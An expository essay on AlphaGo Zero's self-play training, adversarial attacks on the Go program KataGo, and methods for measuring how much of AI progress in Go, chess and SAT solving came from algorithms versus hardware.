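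AlphaGo Zero made that repetition the whole method. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program that started from random play and used no human games. It also dropped the playouts, and it had a single network that returned both a set of move probabilities, p, and an estimate of the result, v. Training went round a loop:

1. The program plays a game against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move with the current network. It records the share of simulations that each move received, called π.
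2. When the game ends, the program applies the rules to find the winner, called z.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
4. The program plays more games with the improved network.

The adjustment reduces a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖².

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The second, a sum over all moves a, is smallest when p equals π. The third penalises large weights θ to discourage the network from memorising its training data. Its constant c is unrelated to the c in the selection rule.

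The program can improve by training on its own output because the search's move probabilities, π, are usually better than the network's, p. The network computes p from a single evaluation of the position, whereas π is based on 1,600 simulations of what might follow, which often reveal that a tempting move fails. Training the network to match π makes each evaluation more accurate, which makes the next search stronger. This process isn't circular because the network is also trained to predict the winner, z, which is determined by the rules of Go rather than by the network's own estimates.

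The loop needed safeguards. If the network wrongly gave a move a low prior, the search might never simulate it, and training would then never correct the error. The researchers therefore mixed random noise into the priors for the first move of each search, with a weight of one quarter. They also replaced the current best network with a new version only if the new version won more than 55% of 400 games against it.

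AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program had overtaken the version that beat Lee, and at the end of the run it beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same training method but started from human games and had some hand-coded knowledge of Go.

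The researchers also trained an identical network on human games alone. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program beat it after less than a day of training. In separate tests of the network's design, switching to a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. The residual design came from image recognition, so a good part of the improvement in Go came from research unrelated to games.

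Five seconds of thinking time per move gave these ratings:

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network with no search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's network, evaluating the position only once per move and without search, was almost as strong as the complete program that had beaten the European champion. Adding search raised its rating by more than 2,100 Elo points. That gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, but nobody played enough games to measure this.

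AlphaZero, described in a 2018 DeepMind paper, applied the same loop to chess and shogi as well as Go. It made fewer assumptions about the game, and its value output predicted an expected score so that it could handle draws. MuZero (2020) searched with a learned model that predicted the consequences of moves, instead of using the rules to work them out, which let DeepMind use it for Atari video games too.

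### Where the cost of search went

At 1,600 simulations per move, a 200-move game takes 320,000 simulations, each adding about one position to the search tree. By comparison, the brute-force estimate is 10³⁶⁰ lines of play. Match games used more simulations than this. In training, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, so at the same speed a player with two hours on the clock could examine around 30 million positions in a game.

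Training took far more computation than any match. If its games averaged 200 moves, the 40-day run evaluated about 9 × 10¹² positions. That is fewer than the 1.4 × 10¹⁴ in the checkers proof, but each position took much more computation. The larger network has 78 main layers. For each of the 361 points on the board, each layer combines 256 numbers from each of nine neighbouring points into 256 new numbers, which takes about 213 million multiplications per layer and as many additions. Evaluating one position therefore takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, one self-play game takes about 10¹⁶, and all 29 million games take about 3 × 10²³.

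Almost all of the training compute went to tree search rather than to adjusting the network's weights. The run used 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. If learning from a position takes three times as much compute as evaluating it, a common rule of thumb, adjusting the weights took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.2% of the compute used to play the games. These are estimates from the published design and could easily be off by a factor of two, since many games ended early when one side resigned.

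AlphaGo Zero's developers ran an enormous amount of search once, before any match, and stored the results in the network. Each later game reuses those results and takes about one 29-millionth of the original computation. This is why the network plays so well without search.

The transfer isn't complete, because searching during a game still helps. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) rebuilt AlphaZero for Go as an open project in *ELF OpenGo* and found that doubling the simulations per move still added about 200 Elo points to their final program.

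A budget of 3 × 10²³ FLOP would be far too small if the program had to learn about every position separately. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and training covered about 10¹³ at most. The method works because the network also produces sensible outputs for positions that were not in its training games, provided they resemble positions that were. A brute-force estimate leaves out this regularity in Go, that lessons from one position apply to similar ones. There is no guarantee that the network's outputs will be sensible for positions unlike those in the training games.

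### How a weak player beats a superhuman program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The training resembled AlphaZero's, except that the adversary played against KataGo instead of itself, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers could query that network on any position but could not see its weights.

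The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but it won through a technicality. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game under scoring rules that gave KataGo no credit for territory where the adversary still had stones. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which exploited a real weakness in KataGo's play.

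The second adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chances of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human when it runs 4,096 simulations per move, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on high-end home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

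The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Elo gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent this cycle. A rating earned in ordinary games can be accurate for those games without measuring worst-case performance.

The trick also works for players who can't query the program millions of times beforehand, as the adversary could. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS, and won even after giving it nine stones. Other people have since used the trick against several other programs.

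Extra search probably helps so little because the network guides the search. If the network gives the ring a very high chance of surviving, the moves that threaten it get few simulations, and the positions just before the capture still get good scores. A wrong prediction can therefore make the answer wrong in learned search, whereas it would only slow down an alpha-beta proof.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a patched network using 4,096 simulations.

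Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was a repeated contest in which they trained an adversary, trained KataGo to beat it, and went round again for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small overlapping patches, and its developer had suggested that this might lead it to judge the safety of groups by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program around a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it searches heavily. They then trained new adversaries against all three, and gave the defending program 65,536 simulations per move:

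| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries won with some form of ring. The rings look similar to people, who find them about equally easy to defend against, but training the networks against one version did little to help them against the next.

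Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, which the superko rule forbids. It makes this mistake even though the network's input marks the moves that superko forbids. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023 at 512 simulations per move, well above the 64 that the researchers consider enough for superhuman play. Its win rate fell when KataGo searched more.

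Since changing the type of network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem. A program that only plays opponents with the same blind spots gets no training signal to correct them. The researchers don't claim to have proved this, and they allow that a much deeper transformer might do better.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, an adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against known attacks takes much less computation than finding new ones, which took 18 times as much as the defence in the repeated contest. The researchers think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if someone finds a way to produce them with less computation.

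## How are algorithmic gains measured?

Researchers usually measure an algorithmic gain by comparing how much computation the old and new methods need to reach the same level of performance. If an old chess program must examine a million positions per move to play at 2,000 Elo and a new one needs only 10,000, the gain is a factor of 100. The same two programs may have a gain of 10 at a lower rating and 1,000 at a higher one, so the figure means little without the performance level at which it was measured.

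### Four measures

Let C_old(p) be the least computation with which the old method reaches performance p, and let P_old(C) be the best performance it reaches with computation C. C_new(p) and P_new(C) are the same quantities for the new method. The gain at fixed performance is

G(p) = C_old(p) / C_new(p).

The gain at fixed computation is

ΔP(C) = P_new(C) − P_old(C).

This second gain is measured in the units of the test, such as Elo points or percentage points of accuracy, which makes gains hard to compare. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) points out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but the first removes nearly all the errors and the second removes fewer than half.

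The compute-equivalent gain converts an improvement in performance into a factor of computation. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use it for improvements that developers add to a finished AI system, such as teaching it to use a calculator. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a system with computation C, without the improvement, and measure its performance, p.
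2. Train a system with the same computation and add the improvement. Call its performance p\*.
3. Estimate the computation, C′, that would reach p\* without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In the notation above, the result is C_old(P_new(C)) / C, the gain at fixed performance, measured at the level the new method reaches with computation C.

The third step often fails for lack of data. Toolformer, a language model that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues concluded that the gain was more than 20-fold. To get an exact figure, they would have needed a model without the tools that performed as well as Toolformer.

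A compute-equivalent gain also applies only to the test used to measure it. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language tests. Because the measure counts only training compute, it leaves out any extra compute needed to run the system. One method, in which a second model picks the best of 100 candidate answers, had a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test but required about 200 times as much compute for each use of the system.

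For classic problems such as sorting a list, computer scientists compare how the running time T grows with the size of the problem, n. The gain at a stated size is

G(n) = T_old(n) / T_new(n).

Many simple sorting methods take time proportional to n² to sort n items, while quicksort takes time proportional to n log n on average. Using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors, which could make the real gain larger or smaller, quicksort is about 100 times faster for a list of 1,000 items and about 50,000 times faster for a list of a million. Hernandez and Brown considered this kind of analysis impractical for neural networks, which give approximate answers to problems whose difficulty has no clear measure like the length of a list.

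### Two programs, several gains

Suppose an old game-playing program gains 200 Elo points each time its computation increases tenfold, and a new one gains 300. The table shows how many positions each program must examine per move to reach three different ratings.

| Rating | Old program | New program | Gain at fixed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2,200 | 10 million | 100,000 | 100 |
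| 2,800 | 10 billion | 10 million | 1,000 |

Nobody improved either program between the first row and the last. The gain rises because the new program makes better use of extra computation.

The gain at fixed computation also rises with the number of positions searched. The new program is 300 points stronger with 10,000 positions per move (1,900 against 1,600) and 600 points stronger with 10 million (2,800 against 2,200).

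The compute-equivalent gain itself has two definitions, which give different values at a budget of 10 million positions. Davidson and colleagues measure how much more compute the old program would need to match the new one. The new program plays at 2,800, and the old program would need 10 billion positions to reach that level, so the gain is 1,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measure how much less compute the new program needs to match the old one. The old program plays at 2,200, which the new program can reach with 100,000 positions, so the gain is 100.

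Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern in a real pair of methods when they compared the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with an older type called an LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much training compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They also found that the gains from separate improvements don't simply multiply. For one set of changes, the product of the individual gains was 21.7, but the changes together gave a gain of 7.9.

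### The AlexNet measurement

Studies that measure algorithmic gains in neural networks at fixed performance usually follow the method of Hernandez and Brown. They took as their target the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified photographs better than any earlier system. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five top-ranked labels included the correct one 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs from scratch and counted the FLOP each used to reach that score.

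The count is the number of FLOP per image, times the number of images, times the number of passes through the whole collection. AlexNet took 0.77 billion FLOP per image and 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, took 0.39 billion FLOP per image and only four passes. The number of images is the same for both, so it cancels out:

(0.77 × 90) / (0.39 × 4) ≈ 44.

Over seven years, the computation needed to train a model to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. Most of the gain came from learning in fewer passes over the training data.

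The figure is sensitive to seemingly minor details. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30 instead of 44. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule by which training adjustments shrink, which often raised a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four with little effect on its final accuracy. The pace was about the same at a higher target of 92.9% accuracy, though, where they found a tenfold gain over four years, or a halving every 17 months.

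Hernandez and Brown made a similar estimate for Go. AlphaZero's full training run took 4.4 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero's, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. AlphaZero therefore needed about 8 times less computation (4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000) to reach the same level, a gain made in roughly a year. This estimate covers training only. Because one research group made both programs, Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing the pace with that of image recognition, which a whole field worked on. They did not have enough information to include the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

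### Does the gain already include better hardware?

Moore's law here means the long-running trend for the price of a unit of computation to halve every two years, which makes computation about 11 times cheaper over seven years. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *AI and efficiency*, puts this 11 next to the 44, which can be misread to mean that hardware accounts for 11 of the 44 and software contributed only a factor of four.

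The 44 is a ratio of numbers of operations, so it doesn't include gains from better hardware. A better chip performs each operation faster or more cheaply, but the training run still needs the same number of them. The two gains therefore multiply. If Moore's law had held exactly, matching AlexNet in 2019 would have cost about 480 times less (44 × 11) than in 2012. The 11 is an extrapolation of the old trend, and OpenAI notes that the fall in the price of computation had recently slowed.

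A gain measured in dollars or seconds includes improvements in hardware as well as algorithms. In DawnBench, a public contest, the cost of training a network to 92.9% accuracy on ImageNet fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown attribute the drop to better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip.

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used in the largest AI training runs grew by a factor of 300,000. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured up to 2018 and estimated that effective compute had grown by a factor of 7.5 million. They rightly call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work, since they measured the 25-fold gain on small networks at AlexNet's level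 of performance and applied it to training runs thousands of times larger, where the true gain could be quite different.

### New programs on old machines, and the reverse

A modern chess program may beat an old one partly because its methods are better at any computer speed, and partly because its developers tuned it for computers the old program's developers didn't have. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate these two effects. He wanted to know how much AI software would improve if far more effort went into it, and effort alone would not produce progress that depends on bigger computers.

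The experiment consists of two tests:

1. Run the old program on its original hardware, and find how little computation the new program needs to beat it.
2. Run the new program on modern hardware, and find how much computation the old program needs to beat it.

In Christiano's illustration, the new program wins the first match with 1% of the old hardware, so the gain is 100-fold. The old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware to compete in the second match, so the gain there is 10,000-fold.

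The first test runs both programs at the scale the old one was designed for. Adaptation to bigger machines can't help the new program there, so the gain of 100 comes from better software. The second test runs them at the scale the new program was designed for, so its result combines better software with adaptation. Dividing the second gain by the first suggests that adaptation contributed another factor of 100. In the invented example above, the two tests would give roughly the first and last rows of the table.

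The separation is imperfect. Christiano notes that the first test understates software progress if people have stopped working on programs for small machines, and few programmers still develop chess programs for 1995 computers.

As controls, Christiano also asked that the new program have no more memory than the old machine had, and that it not use tables of solved endgames or other knowledge that took more computation to produce than the old program's developers had available. A commenter objected that the second control is a serious problem for programs with neural networks, because a network playing on a slow machine still benefits from the enormous training run that produced it. Christiano's answer was to use a version of Stockfish, a leading chess program, from before its developers added a neural network in 2020.

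### The chess experiments

In the blog post *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke (2020) limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a chess program with no neural network, could examine. He then had it play some 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and against older programs. He estimated that a 100-megahertz desktop processor from 1994 would be enough for it to play at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips.

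A task has a hardware overhang when existing hardware would be enough for it if better algorithms were known. In chess, hippke estimated the overhang at two to three orders of magnitude in computation.

A year later, hippke (2021) revised the dates in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. His first estimate had relied on general speed ratings for old processors, while the new one used records of how many positions per second Stockfish examines on them. By the new estimate, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer, about ten years before the programs of the time did so on their own hardware. The gap in his earlier chart was closer to 15 years.

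Even the revised date is uncertain. One of his records is for a 1995 Pentium that examines 6,200 positions a second. At the 22.5 seconds per move he assumes, it would examine about 140,000 positions per move, which his measurements show is enough to play well above Kasparov's rating. He warns that the speeds he matches to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few.

The measurements of strength are more useful than the dates. Each row in this selection has one-sixteenth of the computation of the row above:

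| Positions examined per move | Elo | Points lost from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

A gain of 100 Elo points is therefore equivalent to about 16 times as much computation at the top of the table, but less than twice as much at the bottom. An improvement that looks small in Elo on a fast machine may match a very large increase in computation. The losses are probably somewhat exaggerated, because hippke matched the program against slower copies of itself. He reports elsewhere that Stockfish 13 is 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3 when Stockfish's developers test versions against each other, but only 379 points stronger on a rating list with many different programs.

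In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) tested the other direction, first by running Stockfish against Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, overnight on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed that Stockfish was much stronger but gave no way to estimate by how much.

The 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish were close enough to compare. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the newer one. The newer version could match the older one with about a thirtieth of its computation, though hippke played only ten games to check this. These results are nearly equal, so there is no sign that adaptation to bigger machines mattered much over those eight years, but the evidence is weak because the test was small and the period short.

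He later rented a server and tried Rebel again, this time against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which puts it about 941 points behind. Subtracting this from Stockfish's rating gives Rebel 2,689 on a modern machine, compared with 2,415 on a computer of its own time. About 200 times as much computation had therefore gained it 274 points. The total gap between the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new one was 1,215 points, so hippke attributed 23% of the progress to hardware and 77% to software.

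In a separate trial, Stockfish 13 searched only 20,000 positions per move and played evenly against Rebel searching 16 million, an 800-fold gain. These games don't show how much more computation Rebel would need to match Stockfish at full strength. If each further 200-fold increase added another 274 rating points, Rebel would need about 80 million times as much. But the 274 comes from subtracting ratings on two different lists, and if the true figure were 500, the multiple would drop to about 20,000. Diminishing returns would raise either estimate. The second test probably gives a much larger gain than the first for this pair, but these data don't show how much larger.

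The comparisons with Stockfish 13 also violate one of Christiano's conditions. Since version 12, Stockfish has used a neural network by default, so part of what hippke counts as better software comes from training on modern computers.

He first wrote that compute explained 70% of 25 years of progress and algorithms 30%, then swapped the numbers when Christiano queried them. He later gave up on a single percentage, because extra computation brings diminishing returns and the share due to hardware therefore depends on the length of the period. He estimates that share at about 50% over ten years and 22% over 25.

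### The SAT time-leap experiment

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran the same kind of comparison outside games. SAT (satisfiability) is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations, so programs for SAT must avoid trying most of them.

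Fichte and colleagues ran three old programs on a 2019 computer with a 3-gigahertz processor, and three new programs on a 1999 computer with a 467-megahertz Pentium III. They also ran the old programs on the old computer and the new programs on the new one. Each program had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas. The table shows how many formulas each program solved.

| Program | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
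|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| *Average of the old programs* | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of the new programs* | 94 | 191 |

The new programs on the old computer solved an average of 94 formulas, against 80 for the old programs on the new computer. Each group solved 124 formulas in total, counting every formula that at least one of its programs solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

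The averages also show why no single percentage of the progress can be credited to software. From 1999 to 2019, the average rose by 138 formulas, from 53 to 191. Upgrading the software first adds 41 formulas and upgrading the computer then adds 97, so software's share is 30%. Upgrading the computer first adds 27 and upgrading the software then adds 111, so software's share is 80%. Neither order is more correct, because 70 of the 138 formulas are gained only when both are upgraded.

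Adaptation to modern machines may explain part of this. MapleSat19 won a major SAT competition in 2019 and was the best program on the new computer, but the worst of the new programs on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware, but they have no firm explanation.

The choice of formulas also affected the outcome. Fichte and colleagues needed a set that was hard enough to challenge new programs but not too hard for old ones. They left out many recent formulas that were too big for the 1999 computer, because even the new programs would have solved none of these on that machine. They caution that the results might not carry over to other sets of formulas.

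### When the old method can't reach the target

Measuring the gain in Go against brute force gives an absurdly large number. Brute force with perfect pruning would need to examine 10¹⁸⁰ positions, while AlphaGo Zero could examine about 30 million in a long match game, so the gain is more than 10¹⁷². Without pruning, it is more than 10³⁵². The measured gain therefore changes by a factor of 10¹⁸⁰ depending on which of two infeasible methods is the baseline. The comparison also doesn't hold performance fixed, since brute force would play perfectly and AlphaGo Zero does not.

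The ratio is undefined when no amount of computation would bring the old program to the target strength. In the invented example, C_old(2,800) would have no value if the old program stopped improving at 2,700. AlphaGo Zero's network without search is a real example, because more time per move does not make it stronger.

Often nobody can tell whether a method is slow or will never succeed. A SAT program that fails to solve a formula in 900 seconds might have needed 901 seconds or a thousand years. Hernandez and Brown discuss a benchmark for another kind of optimisation problem, which stopped any program still running after 30,000 seconds and recorded 30,000 seconds as its time. If an old program really needed 30 million seconds, the recorded time makes it look 1,000 times faster than it was. A gain measured with a time limit is therefore a lower bound whenever the old method runs out of time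 more often than the new one.

Measuring at fixed performance also leaves out the advance that first reaches a new level, because no earlier method reached that level to allow a comparison. The factor of 44 covers progress after AlexNet but not AlexNet itself, so Hernandez and Brown believe it may strongly underestimate progress in image classification. Their other example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. They think, though nobody has tested it, that simply scaling DQN up to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo used, or more.

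OpenAI mentions the extreme case, in which a new method reduces running time from exponential in the problem size n to a fixed power of n. Going from 2ⁿ steps to n³ cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 130 when n is 20 and about 10²⁴ when n is 100. Researchers can measure the first gain by timing both methods, but they have to calculate the second from the formulas because the old method would take too long to run.

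When the ratio is astronomical, Hernandez and Brown recommend plotting performance against computation. Plotting both methods together shows the gain at every performance level that both have reached, and where the measurements for the old method end.

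## How much of the progress in Go came from hardware?

Estimates of hardware's share of the progress in Go range from about a fifth to more than four fifths, and simple calculations on published data can produce either figure. Nobody seems to have tested old and new Go programs on old and new machines, as the SAT time-leap experiment did with SAT solvers. The evidence consists of rating records, tests of single programs at different speeds, and statistics on how strength has risen with computing power.

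### One stone a year

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that Go programs had improved by about one stone (one amateur rank) a year for three decades.

Some of her data come from the Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000. The winning program played strong young humans with a handicap in its favour, for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. Programs gained slightly less than a stone a year on average, but progress was very uneven. The handicap they needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change over another three-year period. A version of the program Zen gained close to one rank a year on the KGS server between 2009 and 2013.

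The early data are poor. David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading programs, warned Grace that before programs joined KGS they rarely played in human tournaments, so they had no ratings. Her figures for those years are informed guesses from Fotland and a Go wiki. Grace's later note, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), concludes only that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 and took more than 30 years from then to reach superhuman play.

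To estimate the effect of hardware, Grace used experiments in which other researchers gave a program more and more simulations per move. One tested Pachi. Another, from 2008, tested MoGo, then among the best programs, and FatMan, which needed 1,024 simulations per move to play as well as MoGo did with 64. For all three programs, each doubling of simulations added fewer Elo points than the last. The gains were about 100 points, enough for a program to beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65% of the time.

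Grace concluded that these gains were "consistent with accounting for around half of all progress". Her method was to take the total progress and subtract a rough figure for hardware. She gives no worked calculation for Go, but it is easy to reconstruct. It needs two further numbers: how often the hardware doubled, and how many Elo points a rank is worth. If a doubling adds 100 points and programs gain one rank a year, hardware's share is:

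| Value of one rank | Hardware doubles every two years | Hardware doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 230 points (KGS) | 22% | 43% |
| 100 points (European Go Federation) | 50% | 100% |

The KGS row is probably the better one, because many of the ratings come from KGS and a rank is worth 230 points under the usual Elo formula. Even those percentages may be too high, since matches between copies of one program tend to exaggerate the effect of speed. But people who entered programs in important tournaments often used much better machines than usual, so some of the recorded progress may be due to unrecorded hardware improvements. Hardware may account for half of the progress, but these data fit a quarter about as well.

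### AlphaGo on one graphics processor and on 280

AlphaGo's developers tested it on many combinations of ordinary processors and graphics processors, with two seconds per move. Silver and colleagues report these ratings:

| Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
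| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The best earlier program in their tests, Crazy Stone, had a rating of 1,929 on 32 ordinary processors.

The day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol began, Brundage used these results in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* to argue that people were overrating the advance in algorithms. With one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen, which had briefly reached about 7 dan on the Go server KGS that January. The largest version of AlphaGo used more computing power than any earlier Go program on record. Brundage thought AlphaGo was probably stronger than its predecessors on equal hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison suggested.

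He was right that hardware mattered, but his argument depends heavily on the first row of the table, where AlphaGo runs on one graphics processor and leads Crazy Stone by 252 points, or about one KGS rank. Adding a second graphics processor raises AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, more than half of the total gain between one processor and 280. This increases its lead over Crazy Stone to 809 points, which implies winning about 99% of games. The one-processor version was probably unbalanced, with 40 parallel searches waiting for a single chip to run both neural networks. Increasing the number of graphics processors 35-fold, from eight to 280, added only 278 points.

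Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's. Grace's figures allow a rough estimate of the result. Going from 32 to 1,920 ordinary processors is just under six doublings, and at 100 points per doubling Crazy Stone would reach about 2,520, still 200 points below AlphaGo with two graphics processors. This estimate is probably generous, because Pachi gained less from extra machines when it ran on a cluster. It suggests that the older programs could not have caught up by adding more of the processors they were built to use. It doesn't prove that AlphaGo needed less computation, since a graphics processor performs far more operations per second than an ordinary one.

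Silver and colleagues also switched off parts of AlphaGo while keeping the same machine and five seconds per move. With playouts and hand-built patterns but neither network, its rating was 1,457. Adding the value network raised this to 2,077, adding the policy network instead raised it to 2,416, and adding both raised it to 2,890. The two networks together added 1,433 points on one machine, compared with 987 points across the whole range of hardware in the table.

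### Adjusting for data and people

Brundage wanted to adjust for data and effort as well as hardware. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games on KGS, and he thought it possible that earlier programs had no comparable data. AlphaGo's team had 15 to 20 people, including experts on computer Go, whereas Grace had found that individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most Go programs. He also pointed out that neural networks were already improving other teams' Go programs. One or two researchers at Facebook had built darkfmcts3, which used up to 64 graphics processors and rose two or three ranks to 5 dan in a few months.

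The adjustment for data looks less important now than it did in 2016, because in 2017 AlphaGo Zero did without human games by using more computation for self-play. A large team helps explain why better algorithms arrived when they did, and so how surprised people should have been, but judging how good those algorithms are doesn't require adjusting for team size.

### Play without search

AlphaGo's policy network needed almost no hardware at playing time when it played without search. The version trained on human games had a rating of 1,517, above the open-source programs Pachi (1,298) and Fuego (1,148) but well below the commercial programs Zen (1,888) and Crazy Stone, and it won 8% of its games against Crazy Stone. The version improved by self-play beat this one in more than 80% of games, which would put its rating around 1,760, still below both commercial programs. Brundage's claim that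 even without tree search AlphaGo "outperformed all existing systems" that used it is therefore too strong.

The network evaluated one position per move, while Pachi ran up to 400,000 simulations on 16 processors, so the hardware used during play cannot explain how the network kept up. But much of the computation had moved from the match to the training before it. Comparing the machines that two programs play on, as Brundage did, leaves out the computation used in training.

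### Computing power and strength since 1990

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure the effect of hardware across the whole history of the game. They collected results of programs against humans, inferred each program's rank from the opponent's rank and the handicap, and converted ranks to Elo on the European scale. They looked up or asked developers for the computing power of each machine, which they could find only from 1990 onwards. The line that best fits their 104 observations is

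Elo = 1,501 + 246 × log₁₀(computing power),

with computing power in billions of FLOP per second. A tenfold increase therefore goes with 246 more points.

The line accounts for 49% of the variation in strength among the programs, compared with 88% for a similar line in chess. The 49% measures how tightly programs cluster around the line. It is not the share of progress in Go that came from hardware, although it is close to Grace's half. A program's strength typically differs from the line by nearly 400 points, or about four European ranks.

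The same study can give a much higher share. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power behind Go programs roughly doubled every year, an increase of 0.29 a year in log₁₀. Multiplying by 246 gives 71 points a year. Programs gained 84 points a year on average, so computing power would account for about 85% of the progress. (The 84 covers a longer period, going back to the 1970s, so the percentage is rough.)

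That 85% is almost certainly too high, because newer programs had better algorithms as well as faster machines, and fitting a line to computing power alone attributes the gains from both to the machines. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this when they attribute progress to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". As a check, they compared changes in strength between consecutive observations with changes in computing power. Larger increases in computing power still went with larger gains in strength, at 209 points per tenfold increase, but they accounted for only 24% of the variation.

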